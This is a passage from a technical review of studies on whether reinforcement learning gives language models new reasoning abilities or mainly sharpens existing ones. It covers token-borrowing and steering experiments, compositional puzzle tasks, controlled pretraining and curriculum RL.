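Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" raised its accuracy to 13.23%, which is 35% of the reinforcement-learning gain. This figure is rough, because forcing "Alright, I" raised accuracy to only 11.61%, and the base model's score without forcing varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run. Some of the benefit may also come from fixing a mismatch with the prompt, since the base model often began by continuing the chat template.

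Accuracy fell to 4.48% when a fixed rule inserted the word "Wait" at set points, and to 0.26% when another rule inserted it after an "Alright" opening. Stopping to check helps only when there is something to check, and a fixed rule often interrupts reasoning that was going well.

### Borrowing the trained model's tokens

The most successful test used both models. At every position, a program compared the base model's most probable next token with the RL-trained model's. If they matched, it sampled from the base model, and if they differed, it inserted the trained model's token. Both models then continued from the same text.

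| Method, Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems | One attempt | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 30.00% |
| Base model, forced to begin "Alright" | 13.23% | 35.00% |
| The same, with the base model's top token wherever the two models differ | 14.74% | 36.67% |
| The trained model's top token wherever the two models differ | 18.44% | 43.33% |
| RL-trained model | 19.32% | 40.00% |

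Borrowing about 4% of the tokens recovered 90.5% of the reinforcement-learning gain, with a 95% interval of 77% to 109%. On MATH-500, the same procedure recovered 87% to 107% of the gain across the three model pairs.

Most of the borrowed tokens look unimportant. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6% were openings or signs of reflection such as "Wait". But each one changed the text that the base model continued from. Answers with borrowed tokens averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the base model's 3,248 and close to the trained model's 6,504.

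The mixture also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead is statistically significant over the trained model but narrowly not over the base model. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole answer, with the trained model chosen 92% of the time, gave the same accuracy but solved only 61.5% in 256 attempts. The mixture has to run both models for every token, so the same number of attempts takes more compute.

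### Steering the base model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to recover the gain without inserting the trained model's words. They used a trained model's internal activations to group the sentences in its reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result. For each kind, they trained a steering vector to push the base model towards that behaviour when added to its activations. Wherever the two models' next tokens differed, the trained model's activations determined which vector to add, and the base model then wrote the token.

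For four models trained only by RL, steering roughly 5% to 12% of tokens recovered about 76% of the gain on mathematics tests. For four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, steering recovered about 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning methods it already has, while distillation adds new ones.

The first half of this conclusion has better support. A dozen vectors can't store solutions to hundreds of problems, so the base model must have supplied most of the content. The low figure for distillation could mean that the distilled models learned new methods, or only that a few vectors can't reproduce their style of reasoning. Recovery also rose with model size, from almost nothing for the two smallest distilled models to 15–20% for the two largest. The method still depends on training, because Venhoff and colleagues fitted the vectors to the trained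 model's tokens and needed that model to choose which vectors to use.

### What the borrowed tokens prove

Zhang and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence than a count of how many tokens differ, such as the one in the URIAL study, because the base model has to finish the answer itself. It shows that the base model can carry out most of the steps in a successful solution once the text is on the right course, but not that it could have found that course alone.

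Even a few tokens from the trained model can give the base model a lot of help. An answer of 6,217 tokens with 4% borrowed contains about 250 of the trained model's choices. None of them was the base model's most probable token, so each had a probability of at most one half, and the chance that the base model would make the same 250 choices by itself is below 1 in 10⁷⁵. It may still solve the problem without them, because many of the choices only reworded the text and other texts lead to the same answer. The base model solved 61.6% of the problems in 256 attempts without help.

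Inserting tokens from a much stronger model might raise the score in the same way, but that wouldn't show that the base model could have solved the problems alone. By Greenblatt and colleagues' standard for a reasonable prompt, inserting 250 well-chosen tokens comes close to supplying the ability. Zhang and colleagues say that their results don't establish whether RL creates reasoning that was unavailable to the base model.

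The base model's own uncertainty also predicted where RL had changed its next-token probabilities most. A score based only on how evenly the base model spread its probabilities ranked a heavily changed position above another position about 95% of the time. So finding the important positions without the trained model is fairly easy, but choosing the right token there is harder. After the "Alright" opening, using the base model's own top tokens at the points of disagreement added 1.5 points to its AIME accuracy, while using the trained model's top tokens added 5.2.

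## When has reinforcement learning taught a model something its starting point lacked?

Borrowed tokens and steering recovered most of the RL gain in mathematics because the base model could already carry out most of the steps. To find out whether RL can also teach a model things it couldn't do before, researchers have looked for tasks where the starting model fails every attempt they can run, and several have then trained such a model to succeed. They mostly used invented puzzles, since nobody can be sure what competition mathematics was in a model's training data.

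### What "new" can mean

A language model almost always has some chance of producing a correct solution, so the claim that RL taught it something new makes sense only for a specified number of attempts. For example, the starting model might solve a problem in none of 128 attempts and the trained model in most of them.

Long tasks show how much depends on that budget. Take again a task with 20 steps that must all be right:

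| Success rate per step | Success rate on all 20 steps | Chance of at least one success in 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 70% | 0.08% | 10% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 77% |
| 95% | 36% | almost 100% |

Between the first row and the last, each step only becomes more reliable, which is sharpening. The change on the whole task is expansion, because the starting model would almost certainly fail it even with 10,000 attempts. Both descriptions are right, and part of the dispute comes from one side talking about steps and the other about whole tasks.

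The overall success rate also doesn't show why a model fails. Suppose one model gets each of the 20 steps right 70% of the time. Another gets 19 of them right 99% of the time, but the last step needs an unusual idea that it produces once in a thousand attempts. Both complete the task about 0.08% of the time, so their pass@k scores are nearly the same. RL would need to make the first model more reliable at every step, but would mainly need to make the second produce the unusual idea more often. Most people would more readily call the second change a new ability, though in both cases RL would be raising a low probability.

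### Practising single steps

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that making steps more reliable is enough to create a new capability. It counts a capability as absent if the success rate is below about 2.3%, the highest rate consistent with 128 straight failures, and as present if the rate is at least one in eight. A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time completes all five 0.24% of the time. At 70% per step, it completes them 17% of the time, so the capability now counts as present even though training only made the steps more reliable.

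To test this, the researchers trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO on single operations in four invented algebraic systems. One system adds letters as if they were numbers, so combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The test problems chained two to five operations together, and the models had never practised chaining. Of the problems that a starting model failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% passed the one-in-eight threshold after training, with an average success rate of about 60%. The product of the success rates on individual steps predicted final accuracy well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

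This is decent evidence that practice on individual steps can make longer problems solvable, but 128 attempts is a small number for concluding that a capability is absent. A model with a success rate of 0.24% would solve the problem at least once in 1,000 attempts 91% of the time, so with that many attempts the paper's own example would count as sharpening. Rewards on the single operations also started near zero and rose sharply within 100 training steps, so some of the gain may come from learning the rules or the answer format. The training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had already mastered.

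### Learning to combine functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, separated knowing the steps from knowing how to combine them. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names. For instance, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters, so "tihess" becomes "tihes". They showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the definitions, collected its correct answers to single-function problems, and fine-tuned it on those answers with the definitions removed, so that it had to remember what each function did.

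In the second stage, the model saw only function names, as in func_2(func_16(x)), and earned a reward for the right output. The researchers trained it on combinations of some functions and tested it on combinations of the others.

| Second-stage training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to two-function problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |
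| RL on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

In the first row, the starting model could apply single functions but usually failed to combine them. RL on single functions had raised its accuracy on them to about 90%, so if combining them added no difficulty, it should have succeeded on two in a row about 81% of the time. More than half of its answers to three-function problems ignored the nesting entirely. After RL on pairs, that error disappeared, and most of the remaining failures were mistakes in applying a single function.

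Training on pairs also helped with deeper nesting, raising accuracy on four functions from 1% to about 15%. Yuan and colleagues then compared the starting model with a model trained by RL on both single functions and pairs, giving each many attempts per problem. On five-function problems, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. On problems with one or two functions, the lead shrank as attempts increased, as it had in Yue and colleagues' tests. Yuan and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found only sharpening because they trained and tested on problems that the base model could already solve.

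The skill partly carried over to the number puzzle Countdown. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown by fine-tuning solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. After RL on single and paired string functions, with no Countdown puzzles, it solved 35%. After RL on single string functions only, it solved 20%. A model with the same string training but no Countdown basics failed completely.

The result for next-token training doesn't tell us about distillation, because the fine-tuned model in the table learned from its own correct answers, not from good worked solutions. He, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a better test of written solutions in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, fine-tuning a model on step-by-step solutions that a program had generated for problems about data structures. The model did well on problems of the sizes it had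 trained on but much worse on larger ones, where RL did better.

It is also unclear how much Llama lacked. A model trained on a lot of Python has processed many nested function calls. The first stage then trained it on about 116,000 answers that each involved a single function, which may have taught it to stop after one. If so, RL would have partly restored an ability that the fine-tuning had suppressed. Prompting the starting model to apply the inner function first, and then the outer one, would help show whether the ability was missing or suppressed.

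Problems with deeper nesting are also longer. In *How does RL induce skill composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora warn that researchers often confuse combining skills with handling longer problems. They treat each Countdown solution as a tree of smaller calculations and track the success rate for each tree shape. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* likewise attributes RL's gains on unfamiliar problems to new combinations of familiar steps.

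### Where combination didn't emerge

In other experiments too, practising skills separately often did not teach models to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models by RL on separate mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but failed in almost all cases when a problem required two together. Yuan and colleagues' explanation is that the training never rewarded combining skills.

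He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct either on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, or on sequences of them. With positions counted from 0, a sequence might insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], delete the number at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. Practice on sequences also improved single operations, but practice on single operations gave only small gains on sequences of insertions and little or no gain on sequences that mixed insertions with deletions. Models from the OLMo and Llama families showed the same pattern.

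The algebra problems in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* repeat one operation, as the sequences of insertions do, which may be why practising single steps worked there. A model that can already pass a result from one step to the next only needs more reliable steps. Otherwise, it also has to learn to pass results along, which single-step practice never rewards.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found a case where even RL on combined problems failed. They invented an arithmetic on 11 relabelled numbers, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on worked solutions, and then trained it with GRPO on problems that chained three to five parts. RL brought large improvements if the worked solutions included some two-part problems, but none if they didn't, even though the model could do each part by itself.

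Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that their result is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The difference may come from the problems RL started with. Yuan and colleagues started with two-function problems, and their model already solved about 5% of three-function ones. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with problems of three to five parts. If their model almost never solved one, nearly every group of eight attempts would have contained only failures, which give GRPO no training signal. Running RL on two-part problems first would test this explanation. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model was also much smaller, with 1.5 billion parameters compared with 8 billion for the Llama model Yuan and colleagues used.

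A second experiment in *Select and Improve* tests whole methods instead of combinations. In half the problems, the model had to find the result of applying several operations to a starting number, which suits working forwards. In the other half, it was given the result and had to find the starting number, which suits undoing the operations from the end. The researchers taught models one method or both on problems of two to five steps, then ran RL on problems of six to nine steps.

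| Methods in the worked solutions | Accuracy on 6–9 steps before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

Before RL, the model that had both methods chose between them more or less at random, and RL taught it to match the method to the problem. The forwards-only model never learned to work backwards and stayed at about 11% on problems that required finding the starting number. RL did improve a method the model already had. Training on the longer problems raised the backwards-only model from 38.9% to 96.0% on the problems that suited its method, but training on problems of two to five steps gave no such gain.

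This is good evidence that RL doesn't readily teach a model a method it lacks, but the runs lasted only 500 to 1,000 steps and used a small model, with a penalty for moving far from the starting point. Longer runs or a weaker penalty might have produced such a method.

### A puzzle family with no successes

The most dramatic success comes from Sun and colleagues, who built a set of programming puzzles called DELTA. Some use a language they adapted from *Manufactoria*, a 2010 Flash game. Programs sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They can only remove colours from the front of the tape, add colours to the end, and send the robot to another instruction. In one family of puzzles, the model must write a program that accepts a robot only if its tape contains a given pattern, such as green-green-red-blue-blue.

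Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. A model could fail a single puzzle 128 times and still have a 2.3% chance of solving it on each attempt. But the test set had 100 puzzles that all need much the same strategy, and 12,800 failures put the average success rate below about 0.02%.

Ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only programs that passed every test, made no progress. Sun and colleagues then rewarded programs for the share of tests they passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, when still almost no program passed every test. They then switched back to the strict reward. The model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100%. On the test puzzles, it rose from 0% to 100%.

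The model could learn from the 450 steps because at least some attempts succeeded. Each step used 768 attempts, 16 at each of 48 puzzles, so the whole period used about 346,000. Even a success rate of one in 10,000 would have produced about 35 correct programs. Because all the puzzles share a strategy, what the model learned from one success could help it with the next puzzle.

The method doesn't always work. On a harder family of *Manufactoria* puzzles, partial credit rose a little and then levelled off, and no program passed every test.

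### Does partial credit supply the missing knowledge?

The partial reward carries more information than a pass or a fail, since it shows which of two failed programs came closer. But it uses the same tests as the strict reward, and the model never sees a correct program or even a correct line. Unlike in distillation, the model has to write everything itself.

Partial credit can also reward programs that detect no pattern. For example, a program that rejects every robot passes each test where rejection is the right result. This may be one reason the scores soon levelled off. Choosing tests that reward real progress therefore takes some human judgement.

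Sun and colleagues also tried replacing partial credit with practice on other puzzles, which comes closer to teaching the missing skill. Training first on puzzles about repeating patterns, which share a method with the target puzzles, led to near-complete mastery of the target family. Training first on puzzles that treat the tape as a binary number did not, although these were about as difficult.

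So the model probably did acquire a strategy that it couldn't use before, through a search that the researchers made easier. The parts of the strategy were not new, since the prompt explained the puzzle language and recognising a pattern in a sequence is a standard programming exercise. The model had lacked a way to recognise one with the language's limited instructions.

DELTA also tests how far learned skills transfer. Sun and colleagues trained the same model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, with separate exercises for features such as gravity or a moving container. On some problems that combined two features, its pass rate rose from almost zero before training to 60% to 70% afterward. They suggest that combining skills is easier in programming than in mathematics because a program can join two pieces of code. But the model stayed near zero on problems that needed a different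 kind of solution, such as those where special starting conditions make the ball repeat its path forever. *OMEGA* similarly found almost no success on mathematics problems that required a new strategy.

### Models with known pretraining

All of these experiments started from models that had been trained on an unknown part of the internet. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, removed that uncertainty by pretraining their own models. The models had 100 million parameters and were trained on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems, each requiring 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. The researchers then ran GRPO on problems from one of four difficulty ranges and measured pass@128. They counted an answer as correct only if every step and the result were right, which rules out most lucky guesses.

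On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised accuracy but not pass@128, regardless of the training range. On longer problems, the result depended on the training range. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations. The largest gain was 42%. Training on problems the model had already mastered, or on ones far too hard for it, worked less well.

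This fits GRPO, which learns only from problems with a mix of successes and failures. Zhang and colleagues call the range just beyond what the model has mastered the "edge of competence". They recommend choosing problems that the model fails on one attempt but solves within many, and updating the selection as the model improves. They also think this edge explains much of the disagreement about RL. Standard mathematics tests resemble the 2-to-10 range, where pretraining leaves RL little room to increase coverage, while invented puzzles resemble the longer problems.

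In a further experiment, pretraining included problems of many lengths set in one kind of story, but only the simplest problems set in a second kind. When these simple problems made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, RL couldn't teach the model to solve harder problems set in the second kind of story. When they made up 1%, it could, even for problems with 20 operations. So the model needed a little earlier exposure to the second kind of story, but not to hard problems set in it.

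These gains count as expansion at a budget of 128 attempts, and the researchers know that the model could not have recalled the longer problems from pretraining, which contained none. But longer problems use the same arithmetic as shorter ones. As in the 20-step example, a model could solve them by making fewer errors per step and keeping track of more intermediate results, without learning any new operation.

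### Shortcuts that pretraining never showed

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, designed a task that a model could not solve just by performing each step more reliably. They pretrained a small model on an invented system of rewriting rules. For example, if *c* can become *ae* and *a* can become *bc*, then applying the rules in reverse shrinks the string *bae* to *bc* and then to *a*. The pretraining data consisted of random sequences of such moves, each using one rule.

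In the RL stage, the model had to shrink a long string to a single target symbol within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, even the shortest solution that applied one rule at a time exceeded that limit. To solve them, the model had to combine steps, for instance by going from *bae* to *a* directly or by shrinking two separate parts of the string at once.

With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the pretrained model solved 62.5% of the easiest problems, whose ordinary solutions did fit. It solved 18.75% of the problems that were one step too long and none of those that were three or four steps too long. After RL, the model could solve problems from these two hardest groups within 16 attempts. Each group had only 16 problems, but the pretrained model had failed all of its roughly 16,000 attempts at each of the two hardest groups, so chance is unlikely to explain the improvement.

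The reward checked only the format and the final symbol, so a model could earn it by guessing. With 20 symbols in the alphabet, a model that jumped straight to a random one would often be right at least once in 16 attempts. The researchers knew every rule, so they could check each move, and they found that the RL model made few invalid ones. Early in training, it mostly got better at single moves. Valid shortcuts became common only after thousands of training steps, and the model then reused the same ones on new problems.

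Fine-tuning on the model's own successful answers worked faster at first but soon levelled off, and it produced many more invalid shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute this to how each method treats failures. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the successes and five of the failures. Fine-tuning copies the whole successful answer, including the shortcut. GRPO gives each success an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so the shortcut becomes less likely because its total is 1.73 − 5 × 0.58, or about −1.2. The same difference may help explain why fine-tuning did so badly in Yuan and colleagues' experiment.

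Pretraining data mattered here too. RL found many shortcuts only if the data often contained several shrinking moves in a row. When Abdulsalam and colleagues kept the total number of such moves the same but spread them out, few shortcuts emerged. They conclude that RL builds procedures from components the base model already has.

With a higher token limit, a model could in principle solve the same problems one rule at a time, so RL taught it a quicker way to reach answers that the rules already allowed. But the quicker way was still new to the model, because the valid combined moves were never among the actions it had seen in pretraining. People also improve this way, for example when they learn to do several steps of algebra at once.

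Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a model about a hundred times larger, this time on simplifying logic circuits. They first fine-tuned it to remove one logic gate at a time. That version rarely solved circuits that needed shortcuts, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with 16 attempts per circuit, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty. It also learned to simplify "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" to X, a step it was neither shown nor required to use in training, and applied this correctly in 7 of 9 circuits. The researchers hid the usual names of the gates, but Qwen was surely trained on text about Boolean algebra, so RL may have helped it connect the new symbols to rules it had already learned.

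### Curriculum training with a teacher

On real mathematics problems, the clearest gain in coverage comes from a method that isn't purely RL. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in three rounds. Each round had three stages:

1. Sample the current model up to 256 times on each training problem and record how many attempts it needs for a first success.
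2. Choose ten problems that it solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it doesn't solve in 256. Fine-tune the model on a teacher's solutions to these 20 problems.
3. Run GRPO on a range of problems that contains enough solvable ones to produce rewards.

Averaged over the five models and three tests (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500), pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Single-attempt accuracy also improved for every model.

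The teacher supplied only about 60 solutions over the three rounds, but they may explain much of the improvement. In Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models, a single demonstration could unlock most of a hidden skill, and in the LIMO study, fewer than a thousand solutions were enough for large gains. A solution to a problem that the model fails 256 times may also contain an idea the model lacks. The result shows that a little outside help followed by RL can extend what a model solves, but not that RL found the new solutions alone. Cai and colleagues argue that when every attempt fails, the model needs some outside structure before it can learn from rewards.

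### From small models to frontier systems

The models in these experiments had between tens of millions and 12 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how much of the findings carries over to the strongest systems. The main result of the logic-circuit experiment held across a hundredfold increase in model size, which is encouraging. In a pilot study of models that call software tools, He and colleagues also found preliminary signs of the same pattern outside invented tasks. Practice on single calls again transferred poorly to tasks that required several.

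Larger models could make expansion easier or harder. A stronger base model can occasionally solve more hard problems, so more of them can produce rewards. A developer with a large budget can also sample far more attempts and find rarer solutions. Frontier models also take on longer tasks, where small improvements in each step matter more. But broader pretraining leaves out fewer kinds of problem, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiments RL didn't raise coverage on problems like those in pretraining.

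A finished model's test scores can't show whether RL taught it something its starting point lacked. In 2025, Sun and colleagues gave their *Manufactoria* puzzles to several leading models. Only GPT-5 had more than minimal success on the medium level, and none of the models solved the hard level. OpenAI has not released GPT-5's base model, so outsiders can't tell whether its lead came from pretraining, training on written solutions or RL. A preliminary test by Yue and colleagues found the usual sharpening pattern in Mistral's Magistral-Medium, but it covered only that model.

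A developer could run a better test on its own checkpoints. The test would need a family of puzzles written after pretraining ended, enough samples from the base model to put a tight limit on its success rate, and an RL run on that family without a teacher's solutions. Sun and colleagues' experiment mostly follows this design, except that it started from an instruction-tuned model with 4 billion parameters.
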